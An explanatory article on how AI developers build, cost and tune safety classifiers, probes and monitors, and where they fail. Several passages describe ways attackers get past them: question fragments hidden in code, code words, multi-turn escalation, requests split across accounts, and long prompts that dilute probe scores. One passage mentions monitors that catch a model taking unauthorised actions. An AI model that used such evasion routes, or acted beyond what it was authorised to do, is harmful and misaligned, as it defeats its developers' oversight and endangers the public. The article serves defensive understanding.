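# Releasing safety classifiers with AI models: how they work, what they cost users, and what frameworks require

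## What a safety classifier is and what it means to release one with a model

A safety classifier is an automated system, separate from an AI model, that checks the model's conversations for content the developer wants to stop. When it finds such content, it can block the answer, end the conversation or send the request to a weaker model. Developers now release classifiers with their most capable chatbots because those chatbots can give real help with biology, chemistry and hacking, and a few of the people seeking that help intend to use it in an attack.

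On 9 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then the most capable model it had offered to the general public. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that its writer asked the model "What is protein?" a day after the release. The question triggered a classifier, evidently one that covers biology, and the system switched the conversation to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. By the time the article came out, Fable 5 answered the question normally.

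When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it intentionally blocked almost all biology queries, even those on harmless subjects such as protein. Two months later, it explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that the model could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks, and that it did not yet have a classifier precise enough to separate dangerous requests from the rest. Blocked queries went to a less capable model instead of being refused, which is called fallback. The fallback model for biology is now the newer Claude Opus 5. In Anthropic's apps, users see a notice of the switch and a label showing which model answered, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.

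### What acts on a request, and when

A classifier is one kind of safeguard, the general word for any measure against harmful use. Other safeguards are easy to mistake for a classifier because users who don't get an answer seldom know which safeguard was responsible. This is true, for example, of someone who asks for help growing a dangerous virus.

Access limits apply before this person types anything, because an ordinary account cannot reach Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. (A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its capabilities, tests and safeguards.) Mythos 5 runs with some of the classifiers lifted, and Anthropic gives it only to vetted partners, beginning with organisations that defend critical software.

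The person then sends the request to Fable 5, and the classifiers screen it. They check everything the model reads, including attached files, web search results and stored memory, so text the user never wrote can trigger a block. If a classifier flags something at this stage, Fable 5 writes nothing. The weaker model may take over, but Anthropic runs classifiers on that model too, so the request can be blocked again.

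If no classifier flags a request, the model itself may still refuse it, because developers train the model to decline certain requests. This refusal comes from the same network that writes the model's other answers. If the model starts to answer instead, a classifier can still cut the answer off partway through.

Some safeguards operate only after a conversation ends. Anthropic announced at launch that it would keep all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days, in part to find attacks spread over many requests that each look harmless. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes one method for this, in which software summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries for patterns across an account. The findings can lead to a warning or, in severe cases, a ban, which prevents further answers but doesn't undo those the person already has.

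OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, arranges its safeguards in much the same order. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists refusals by the model, then classifiers, then "offline detection and threat disruption". These layers overlap a little, because Astra also refuses a broader range of hacking requests when they come from an account that OpenAI has assessed as higher risk. OpenAI runs another set of classifiers over Astra's reasoning and actions, which stop the model when it seems to be doing something nobody authorised. Their purpose differs from that of the classifiers in the protein case, which guard against misuse by people.

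### Why refusal training is not enough

People confuse refusal training and classifiers more than any other pair, and Anthropic's API returns the same "refusal" code for both. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) points developers to a separate field that names the classifier responsible. Refusal training is built into the model's weights, whereas a classifier is a separate piece of software. Anthropic could therefore rewrite the biology classifier's rules and retrain it in August 2026 without changing the model. It can also lift a classifier for a trusted customer, which is how it made two products from one set of weights.

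A separate classifier also means that an attacker has to get past both the model and the classifier. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), researchers generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts, which try to get past a model's safeguards, and ran them against an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model alone blocked 14% of them. With classifiers added, the system blocked more than 95%. The researchers had filled the set with the most effective attacks they knew of, so the 14% doesn't show how the model handled ordinary harmful requests.

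Refusal training has also improved a lot since then. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI still uses classifiers in addition to this training. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the jailbreak tests measure "only one layer" of protection, because testers ran them on the model without the production safeguards.

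Running a classifier separately from the model makes an attacker's job harder, but attackers can still get past it. Google Cloud, which sells access to Google's Gemini models, tells customers that its content filters are robust against jailbreaks because they form a layer independent of the model. But when Anthropic invited the public to attack its classifiers for a week in February 2025, one entrant found a universal jailbreak, a single approach that drew detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions.

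### Errors, dual use and uplift

Classifiers make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless request or answer that the classifier flags, such as the protein question or a parent's question about which cleaning products are unsafe to mix. A false negative is harmful content that it misses, such as a fake bank message that a fraudster gets by claiming it is a sample for staff training.

Something is dual use if it has both legitimate and harmful uses. A lesson in picking locks, for example, can help both a burglar and a homeowner who has lost the key. Biology has many such cases. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a high blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure fall sharply.

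Uplift is help with causing harm, beyond the help a person could get from other sources. A list of poisonous garden plants provides almost none, because any library has one. A tutor who can work out why a person's experiment failed provides much more.

Uplift also explains why fallback lets Opus answer a question that is too dangerous for Fable 5 to answer. Anthropic is withholding whatever the stronger model could add, rather than forbidding the topic, because it judges that a weaker model's answer helps an attacker less. This reasoning holds only while Fable 5 is actually more capable than Opus and Opus is itself safe enough to offer.

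Dual use makes "false positive" harder to interpret. Anthropic counts a false positive when a classifier fires on content outside the scope the company has set, and that scope includes much of virology, toxicology and molecular design. If a vaccine researcher's routine question falls within it, the researcher loses Fable 5's answer, but the block does not count as a false positive because the classifier worked as intended. Better accuracy would not help this researcher, but a narrower scope would, as would trusted access, a programme that gives vetted users looser safeguards. A false positive rate calculated on Anthropic's definition leaves out such cases, so a reported fall in the rate does not mean that fewer of these researchers are blocked.

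### Three meanings of "released with the model"

The phrase covers three arrangements, and they put the off switch in different hands.

With Fable 5 and Astra, the developer runs the classifiers on its own servers and users cannot remove them. People who use Anthropic's apps can turn off the automatic switch to a weaker model, but a flagged request then pauses the conversation. Companies that build software on Fable 5 have slightly more control. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, they get only a refusal by default and must opt in to a fallback. Anthropic alone decides what the classifiers cover, model by model and topic by topic.

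Google Cloud instead lets companies that build on Gemini adjust how readily its classifiers block sexual, hateful, harassing or dangerous content. The strictest listed setting blocks anything rated low or above for probability or severity of harm, and the loosest blocks only what is rated high. These filters check the model's responses but not the prompts. Customers cannot turn off the separate filters for child sexual abuse material and recited copyrighted text. Google Cloud says the adjustable filters will sometimes block benign content and miss harmful content. The business chooses how to balance those errors for its users.

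A developer can also publish a classifier as a separate file alongside an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run). Meta has done this since 2023 with a series of classifiers called Llama Guard. Whoever runs the model decides whether to run the classifier too. This suits a school or start-up that wants to protect its users, but it doesn't stop an attacker who runs the model themselves, because they can leave the classifier out.

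### From content filters to weapons classifiers

Automatic filters are older than chatbots. In 2017 Jigsaw, a unit of Google, released Perspective, a service that scored online comments for toxicity. In 2022 OpenAI gave developers a free moderation tool that sorted text into categories such as hate, violence and sexual content. Tools like these dealt mainly with abusive or offensive text. They often supplied a score that a website's operators or moderators used to decide what to do, so one wrong score seldom did much damage.

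In 2025, developers began to use classifiers to block help with weapons. Anthropic's work that February targeted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms. It started from a written list of allowed and forbidden content, which permitted recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused so many harmless queries that Anthropic doubted it was practical to deploy, and a revised version had to refuse fewer. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, classifiers could also stop an answer mid-stream for outside developers starting with the Claude 4 models, which came out that May. In June, OpenAI saw its models approaching the level of biological capability that its rules class as high, and it responded with a plan that listed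 detection, monitoring and enforcement separately from model training.

Safeguards against hacking came next. OpenAI released the first model it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity in February 2026, and strengthened its safeguards with each later launch. Anthropic then widened the scope of its classifiers sharply when it released Fable 5 in June. It had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it was no longer sure this was enough, because it was more worried about well-resourced attackers and its models had become better at real laboratory science. The new classifiers covered most of biology and chemistry, as well as cybersecurity and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. Even so, in Anthropic's early figures, fewer than 5% of sessions had any fallback. By the autumn, Anthropic was also running classifiers on its small, cheap model,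 Claude Haiku 5.5.

### Who pays and who decides

Releasing a safety classifier with a model raises the questions of who bears the consequences when the classifier misses a harm, who bears them when it blocks someone it shouldn't, and who decides at launch how much of each kind of error to accept.

When a classifier misses a harmful use, the people hurt are mostly outsiders. If an attack takes down a hospital's computers, the patients may never have used the model, and nobody asked them about its release. Biological misuse could do far more harm, though that harm is also far less certain. With the new classifiers in place, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from novel chemical or biological weapons as low, but higher than for any of its previous models, "and with significant uncertainty".

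When a classifier blocks a legitimate request, it hinders the user, who may be a student, a nurse or a security engineer trying to fix the same flaw that the classifier is meant to stop others from exploiting. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious link to cybersecurity. Some wrong blocks also slow research, which hurts patients who would have benefited from faster progress and who will never know that a classifier was involved.

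The developer is the first to decide whether to launch a model. At Anthropic, staff experts write up what a new model can do, colleagues comment, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision on how the model changes the company's risk analysis. Outside testers contribute evidence. OpenAI cleared Astra under its own Preparedness Framework, which is a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. Both companies have reasons to avoid blocking legitimate users and to avoid missing dangerous use, since blocked customers leave and a disaster would be ruinous. But they would bear only a fraction of the harm from either error, and they choose whether to launch with an imprecise classifier, wait for a more precise one, or launch with none.

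## How classifiers detect harmful content

How many false alarms and missed detections a developer has to accept at launch depends on how well its classifiers separate harmful exchanges from harmless ones. A classifier estimates harm indirectly, by turning text or numbers from inside the model into a score, and it has to do this while the user waits.

Software first splits a user's message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a classifier can score these before the model starts to answer. The model then writes its answer one token at a time. Chatbots usually stream the answer, showing each piece as soon as it is ready. A classifier that scored only the complete answer would flag harmful content after the user had already read it, so classifiers also score the answer repeatedly as it is written.

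The score usually starts out as a logit, a number $z$ that can take any value. A standard formula turns it into an estimated probability of harm:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A logit of 0 means a probability of 50%, a logit of 2 about 88%, and a logit of −3 about 5%. The developer chooses a threshold, and the system acts on anything that scores above it.

The yeast question shares many words with questions about growing dangerous microbes. Whether the classifier gives it a high score depends on the classifier's training examples and on how much of the exchange the classifier reads.

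### A written rulebook and synthetic examples

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers of February 2025 are named after their written list of allowed and forbidden content, which Anthropic calls a constitution. For example, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly restricted group under the treaty that bans chemical weapons.

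A classifier needs many labelled examples of both harmful and harmless content, but few real conversations are harmful. Anthropic therefore used Claude to write prompts and answers for every category in the constitution. The researchers translated these into other languages and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers would recognise more than plain requests in English. They also added a fixed set of harmless queries from a contractor to reduce false positives.

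Anthropic trained two classifiers on this data. An input classifier scored the prompt, and an output classifier scored the answer as it streamed.

If attackers find a new trick, Anthropic can edit the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers. But the classifiers learn what counts as harmful only from these synthetic examples, and the questions a language model writes can differ from those users type. In its January 2026 paper on the successor system, Anthropic lists training data closer to real traffic as a likely improvement.

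The two classifiers increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations that Anthropic checked, the refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with the classifiers, or about 19 more refusals. The difference was not statistically significant, so the true increase could have been zero or twice as large.

### Why the successor reads both sides

Scoring the prompt and the answer separately let some attacks through. In later tests, attackers broke a forbidden question into fragments, scattered them through what looked like an ordinary program, and told the model to put them back together. Each fragment looked harmless to the input classifier. Other attackers got the model to answer in code words, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings". The output classifier received only the answer, which appeared to be about food.

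The successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, replaces this pair with an exchange classifier. It scores the prompt first, then the answer in batches of tokens, each time together with the prompt. An answer about flavourings looks much more suspicious next to a prompt that sets up the code. Anthropic needed no new training method, because its existing input classifier worked well when researchers ran it on the whole exchange. Testers then found serious vulnerabilities less than half as often per attempt.

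The new arrangement made the safeguards 50% more expensive to run because it replaced the small output classifier with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, which now processed every answer as well as every prompt.

### The cascade

To reduce compute, Anthropic put a lighter classifier in front of the compute-intensive one. The first classifier screens every exchange and passes only those it flags to the second, an arrangement engineers call a cascade. A flag from the first classifier doesn't block anything, so Anthropic can let it flag exchanges often. For example, it might flag the exchange with the student whose yeast was dying without the student ever knowing.

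The average cost of checking an exchange is

$$C = c_1 + q\,c_2$$

where $c_1$ is the cost of the cheap classifier, $c_2$ the cost of the expensive one, and $q$ the share of exchanges that the cheap one escalates. In Anthropic's first cascade, the cheap classifier cost about a third as much as the expensive one and escalated about 10% of traffic. Setting $c_2$ to 1 gives $C \approx 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$. The cheap classifier accounts for about 77% of that total, simply because it runs on everything.

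This cascade cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier. Much of the saving came from a newer model and more efficient software rather than from the cascade. The new expensive classifier, which used both, would have cut the cost by a factor of three on its own.

The final version of the system replaces the cheap text classifier with a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal states and costs almost nothing to run. Anthropic tried it on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. This was a shadow deployment, in which a system scores real conversations without affecting them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system marked 0.05% for refusal. For every million exchanges, that works out as follows:

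- 945,000 pass after the probe alone has scored them.
- 55,000 go on to the larger classifier.
- 500 end in a refusal.

The system blocks about 1 in 110 flagged exchanges (500 of 55,000). If the probe decided alone at the same threshold, it would block every flagged exchange.

Harmful exchanges that the probe misses never reach the larger classifier, a weakness of cascades that these figures don't show. Suppose the probe flags 98% of harmful exchanges and the larger classifier catches 95% of those. The system then catches 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%, and improving the larger classifier can't raise the total above 98%. In its first cascade, Anthropic therefore set the initial classifier's threshold to flag the vast majority of the attacks collected in its own tests.

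### What the probe computes

When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The model uses them to choose the next token and then discards them. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results:

$$z_t = W^{\top}\psi_t + b$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, and training sets the weights $W$ and the constant $b$.

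The sum takes very little computation because it uses values the model has already computed. For a probe on Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open-weight model from Google, Anthropic estimates about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many.

Raw probe scores fluctuate from token to token. In a streaming system, one spurious spike is enough to stop an answer, so Anthropic trained the probe on the average of the last 16 logits. On live traffic, the probe uses a moving average that gives the newest tokens the most weight, because this requires storing only one number.

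The labels cause a subtler problem. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to produce a score at every token. Imagine two conversations that open with the same harmless paragraph about fermentation. One goes on to a toxin and the other sticks to beer. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared paragraph towards 50%, since it carries the label "harmful" half the time. Anthropic instead weights each token's contribution to training by

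$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar{z}_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau)}$$

where $\bar{z}_t$ is the averaged logit and $\tau$, which Anthropic set to 1, controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. Tokens that already score high count most. The probe can therefore score the fermentation paragraph as harmless at almost no penalty, and training concentrates on the passage about the toxin. A confident alarm anywhere in a harmless conversation carries a heavy penalty, which makes sense when a single alarm can end the answer.

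The researchers tested these choices on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract dangerous information. They first set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, so that none could score better just by refusing more. The averaging and the weighting each reduced the number of attacks that got through, and using both worked best. Averaging over far fewer or far more than 16 tokens gave worse results. A probe that read every layer of the model let through about 1.4% of attacks, and probes that read fewer layers let through more.

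On the same test, the probe beat the low-compute text classifier from the first cascade and nearly matched the high-compute one, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5. But it flagged more harmless scientific questions, which is a good reason not to let it block anything by itself.

### Combining the two scores

When the probe escalates an exchange, the system keeps the probe's score and averages it with that of the larger classifier:

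$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose the yeast question gets a logit of 2 from the probe and −3 from the classifier. The combined logit is 0.55 × 2 − 0.45 × 3 = −0.25, which is a probability of about 44%. With a threshold of 50%, the student would get the answer.

Averaging helps because the two classifiers make different mistakes. The probe uses the protected model's activations, while the larger classifier is a separate model that uses the text. When the researchers ranked attack attempts by score, the rankings from the probe and the larger classifier were less similar than those from two text classifiers. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier let through far fewer attacks than either did alone, while combining two text classifiers helped only modestly. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair using the same data on which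 they reported the results, which makes the results look slightly better than they should. Equal weights worked almost as well, so the exact weights matter little.

Anthropic compared four designs on cost and on the share of real traffic they refused:

| Design | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
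| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic estimates that the last design would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system. At that cost, a developer can afford to check every exchange.

The new system refuses about a third less often than the older design. When Anthropic rebuilt the older design and measured it on real traffic, it refused 0.073% of requests, compared with 0.05% for the new system. Anthropic describes the reduction as 87%, but that figure uses a starting rate of 0.38% from the 2025 sample, in which the increase in refusals was not statistically significant. The new system refuses slightly more than the two designs that came in between.

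### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

OpenAI also runs a check that uses little compute before one that uses more, but its first check looks for a topic instead of an attack. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a fast topical classifier that determines whether a message concerns either of two areas: biology and chemistry, or cybersecurity. Anything on topic goes to a safety reasoner, a language model trained to identify which part of a written list of threats a response falls under, if any. The reasoner blocks responses that fall under the parts marked as high risk. GPT-6 Astra uses the same design.

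Under this arrangement, the yeast question would probably go to the reasoner just because it is about biology, as would most questions from a microbiology course. The filter should miss fewer attacks, because a topic is easier to recognise than an attack, but it sends more harmless traffic to the reasoner, which uses more compute.

OpenAI compares the reasoner to gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that classifies content by reading a written policy and reasoning about how it applies. A developer can change such a model's rules by editing the policy. According to OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, the model can need a lot of time and computing power, and classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform it. The time and computing power required help explain why OpenAI doesn't run a reasoner on everything.

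When an answer is streamed, the user may have read harmful text before a slow reasoner reaches a verdict. To address this, OpenAI added activation classifiers with GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, which monitor the model's activations as it writes. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the stream while a separate check examines the content. If the check confirms the harm, the system stops the answer. Otherwise, the stream resumes after a short delay.

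OpenAI uses the pause for higher-risk cases on its more capable models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, but not on Luna, the smallest of the family. On Sol and Terra, activation classifiers also serve as topic filters, alongside an updated version of the older filters. If any of these filters flags a message, it goes to the reasoner. Dangerous messages are therefore less likely to go unflagged at the first stage, but more harmless ones are sent to the second.

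OpenAI measured the system's recall, the share of harmful examples that it flagged:

| Area | Prompts | Answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

OpenAI deliberately made the test hard by combining borderline cases from real traffic, conversations its investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour not yet seen in real use. The fifth of cybersecurity cases the system missed therefore doesn't show how much real misuse gets through. The card also gives no false positive rate with these figures, and recall means little without one, since a classifier that flagged everything would have 100% recall.

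The cybersecurity row suggests that checking both the prompt and the answer adds little to checking the answer alone. The prompt check misses 25.1% of cases and the answer check misses 20.2%. If the three figures describe the same examples, and the two checks failed independently, both would miss only about 5% of cases (25.1% of 20.2%), but the combined system misses 19.4%. Whatever makes a dangerous hacking request hard to recognise seems to make the answer hard to recognise too.

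Astra's separate monitor for unauthorised actions runs while the model continues working, and OpenAI acknowledges that a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes.

### Google's probes and very long prompts

Probes can fail badly on text that differs from their training data. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, encountered this problem at Google DeepMind while building probes to detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. These probes read only the user's input, at a single layer in the middle of the model.

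The team trained the probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens. They made the long attacks by placing a harmful request before, after or among collections of computer code. A simple linear probe missed 99.13% of these attacks because it averages its scores over all the tokens, so 100 suspicious tokens among 900,000 harmless ones carry only about 0.01% of the weight.

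An attention probe does somewhat better because it learns to give some tokens more weight than others. But the weights must still add up to one over the whole prompt, so a large amount of harmless code can outweigh a short harmful request. This probe missed 87.88% of the long attacks.

A probe can judge a prompt by the highest score it gives any token. One probe that did this missed none of the long attacks, but it also flagged 43.97% of the long harmless prompts, because in a prompt of a million tokens, a few will score high by chance.

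Kramár and colleagues selected a design between these extremes. It slides a window of ten tokens along the prompt, takes a weighted average inside each window, and keeps the highest average. A short harmful request can fill a window, whereas a single stray token has less effect because its neighbours pull the average down. This probe missed 3.03% of the long attacks and flagged 1.23% of the long harmless prompts, without training on long text.

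The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that perform best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and independently found ones that keep the highest scores. The best of these performed about as well as the sliding windows. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

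| Classifier | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 0.5% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, highest scores only | 43.97% | 0.0% | 2.70% | 21.93% |
| Attention probe, sliding windows | 1.23% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 2.64% |
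| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.17% | 1.34% | 29.34% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 0.7% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 2.04% |

The weighted error covers these tests and several others. It counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because nearly all traffic is harmless.

The last row shows an ordinary language model that the researchers simply instructed to classify prompts. The sliding-window probe performs nearly as well and costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. For Flash, the paper's main results table doesn't support one caption's claim that the probes are better than the language models, and the error bars are too wide to show which is better.

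Kramár and colleagues got their best results by combining the probe and Flash in a cascade with two thresholds. The system passes prompts with very low probe scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends only the uncertain ones in between to Flash. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash produced a lower error than either classifier did alone, and a cascade could already beat Flash at roughly one fiftieth of its cost.

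In the Google design, a probe can flag a prompt by itself when its confidence is high, whereas the probe in Anthropic's cascade can only escalate, so a larger classifier contributes to every refusal. Google's approach saves money on the clearest attacks, but nothing corrects the probe's high-confidence errors. Google has since drawn on this research to put misuse probes into Gemini products.

### Where detection breaks down

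Dual-use requests are hard to classify because a security engineer and an attacker can ask about the same flaw in the same words, and a classifier given only those words cannot distinguish between them.

Kramár and colleagues had security experts collect short, legitimate questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how hackers got into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. The sliding-window probe flagged 6.71% of these questions, compared with 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14.09%, compared with 0.3%. Flash wrongly flagged fewer ordinary prompts than the probe but about twice as many of the hard cases, so a larger classifier does not necessarily prevent these false alarms. Resolving some of these cases requires information from outside the conversation, such as proof of who the user is.

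Detection is also less reliable when the harm builds up gradually. The multi-turn attacks in the Gemini tests started with innocent or ambiguous questions and became openly malicious after several messages. The sliding-window probe missed 26.25% of them, even though its training data included conversations of this kind and it had access to every message.

If the steps are spread over separate conversations, a classifier that scores one exchange at a time has even less context. One account might ask how a certain type of server works, another about a known flaw in it, and a third for help debugging a script. Each request could be reasonable on its own. OpenAI lists this among the threats it planned for with Astra, warning that users can combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools.

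In response, OpenAI has given its monitors more context for users it considers high risk, a measure it announced before Astra's release. This can help only after a user has been marked as high risk, which a person may avoid by splitting the work across several new accounts. Another obstacle is that some requests from outside developers' software lack a lasting conversation identifier, and OpenAI says its monitor for unauthorised actions cannot join these into a single history.

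OpenAI has a reason to worry less about any single harmful answer that a classifier fails to block, at least in biology. It expects that someone trying to build a biological weapon would need repeated, specific help with things that go wrong, so frequent blocks would slow them down even if some answers got through. This argument is plausible for a novice who depends on the model at every step, but weaker for an expert who needs only one or two missing pieces.

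Finally, activation classifiers don't carry over from one model to the next. The number at a given position in GPT-5.6 Sol's activations has no particular relation to the number at the same position in Astra's, so OpenAI trains and tunes these classifiers separately for each model. When it gave GPT-6 Sol the same safeguards as GPT-5.6 Sol in September 2026, it still had to fit the activation classifiers to the new model. A developer can't finish that work until the model is nearly finished, which leaves less time to test the classifier before launch.

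Text classifiers are more portable, since any model's answers are text, but they need to be retested whenever the surrounding software changes. While developing its own system, Anthropic found that bugs in this software could work as jailbreaks, however good the classifier was.

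## How the blocking threshold is set

The developer sets a threshold, which is the classifier score at which the system acts. A lower threshold catches more harmful exchanges but also blocks more harmless ones. The right threshold depends on how bad it is to miss a harmful exchange compared with blocking a harmless one.

### The decision rule

Let $p$ be the probability that an exchange is harmful, $B$ the cost of blocking a harmless exchange, and $H$ the cost of letting a harmful one through. Answering has an expected cost of $pH$, and blocking has an expected cost of $(1-p)B$. Blocking is therefore the cheaper choice when

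$$pH > (1-p)B, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p > \frac{B}{B+H}$$

If wrongly blocking a harmless request and missing a harmful one were equally bad, the threshold would be a 50% chance of harm. For weapons, missing a harmful request is far worse. Suppose a wrong block wastes ten minutes of a user's time and a missed harm is a million times as bad, equivalent to about 19 years of one person's time. That is less than most people would lose by dying in an attack, yet it lowers the threshold to 1/1,000,001, or about one in a million. At that threshold, the classifier would block the question from the student with the dying yeast even if the chance of harm were only one in 100,000.

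A milder response to a flag lowers the threshold further. If giving the user a weaker model's answer instead of a refusal cuts $B$ to a fifth, the threshold should fall to about one in five million. OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol fit this reasoning. They block roughly ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity than those of earlier models, and OpenAI lets users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

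Fallback also changes $H$, which should count only the harm that a block prevents. If the weaker model would help an attacker half as much as the stronger one, sending the request to it prevents only half the harm. With $B$ at a fifth of its earlier value and $H$ at half, the threshold is about one in 2.5 million.

### Why developers can't simply apply it

Nobody knows $H$. Estimating it requires the chance that the person means harm and can carry it out, the chance that this answer determines whether they succeed, and the damage if they do. Experts could easily disagree about each of these by a factor of ten, and a tenfold change in $H$ changes the threshold about tenfold.

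The harm from one miss also depends on what else the classifier misses. Anthropic illustrated this in its 2025 paper with a simple model of a weapons project as a chain of steps. It assumed that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, based on its most successful tester. If the attacker needs detailed answers at all of ten steps, the chance of getting them is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. On those assumptions, a single missed exchange helps the attacker little by itself, but the calculation treats the steps as independent and equally hard, which real steps are not.

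Very low scores are also hard to check. A classifier is well calibrated at 1% if about 1% of the exchanges it gives that score are harmful. A developer can check that with a few thousand examples. To check a score of one in a million, the developer would have to examine many millions of exchanges with that score and reliably find the handful that are harmful.

There is a further reason not to read a score as a real-world probability. Developers train classifiers on data with far more harmful examples than real traffic contains. Suppose half the training examples are harmful, but only one real exchange in a million is. Even if the classifier has learned the training data perfectly, its score $s$ corresponds to real odds of

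$$\frac{p}{1-p} \approx \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

A score of 50% then corresponds to a real probability of about one in a million, and a score of 99% to about one in 10,000. A developer that sets its threshold at a score of 50% may still be following the decision rule, because in this example that threshold is right if a missed harm is about a million times as bad as a wrong block.

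### What they do instead

In 2025, Anthropic tried many pairs of thresholds for its input and output classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits meant to restrict wrong blocks. The whole system could refuse at most 5% of single-message queries from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Compared with the model alone, it could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate on longer WildChat conversations and at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of prompts for detecting wrongful refusals.

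This method is practical because it needs no estimate of $H$ and no count of real attackers. But the limit doesn't change when a more capable model raises $H$, so someone has to notice the increase and decide to accept more wrong blocks.

Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds for their Gemini probes by minimising their weighted error, which gives the rate of false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the rate of missed attacks. This looks like the reverse of the decision rule, as if annoying a user were ten times worse than helping an attacker. It isn't, because each rate has a different denominator. If a fraction $\pi$ of traffic is harmful, the average cost per exchange is

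$$\pi H \times \text{(share of harmful exchanges missed)} + (1-\pi)B \times \text{(share of harmless exchanges blocked)}$$

For the second term to carry ten times the weight of the first, $H/B$ must be about $1/(10\pi)$. If one exchange in a million is harmful, the Google weights treat a missed attack as 100,000 times worse than a wrong block. If one in 10,000 is harmful, the ratio is only 1,000. The same weights can express very different values, depending on a base rate that is hard to measure. (The actual sum runs over several datasets of each kind, so these ratios are approximate.)

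Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on harmless questions that resemble attacks one twenty-fifth the weight of false alarms on ordinary traffic, because they considered it acceptable to flag such questions occasionally. As a result, most people get few false alarms, but a security engineer who asks these questions all day gets far more than average.

### When harm is rare, most refusals are wrong

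Suppose 10 out of 10 million exchanges are harmful, the classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones, and the system refuses 0.05% of all exchanges. The 0.05% is the rate Anthropic measured for its newest design in the January 2026 paper. The number of harmful exchanges and the 90% are invented.

- The system refuses 5,000 exchanges.
- Of these, 9 are harmful and 4,991 are harmless.
- One harmful exchange gets through.

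About 0.18% of the refusals are correct, or 1 in 556. A refusal is therefore very weak evidence that the user meant harm. For half the refusals to be correct, the system would have to catch the same 9 harmful exchanges while refusing only 18 exchanges in 10 million.

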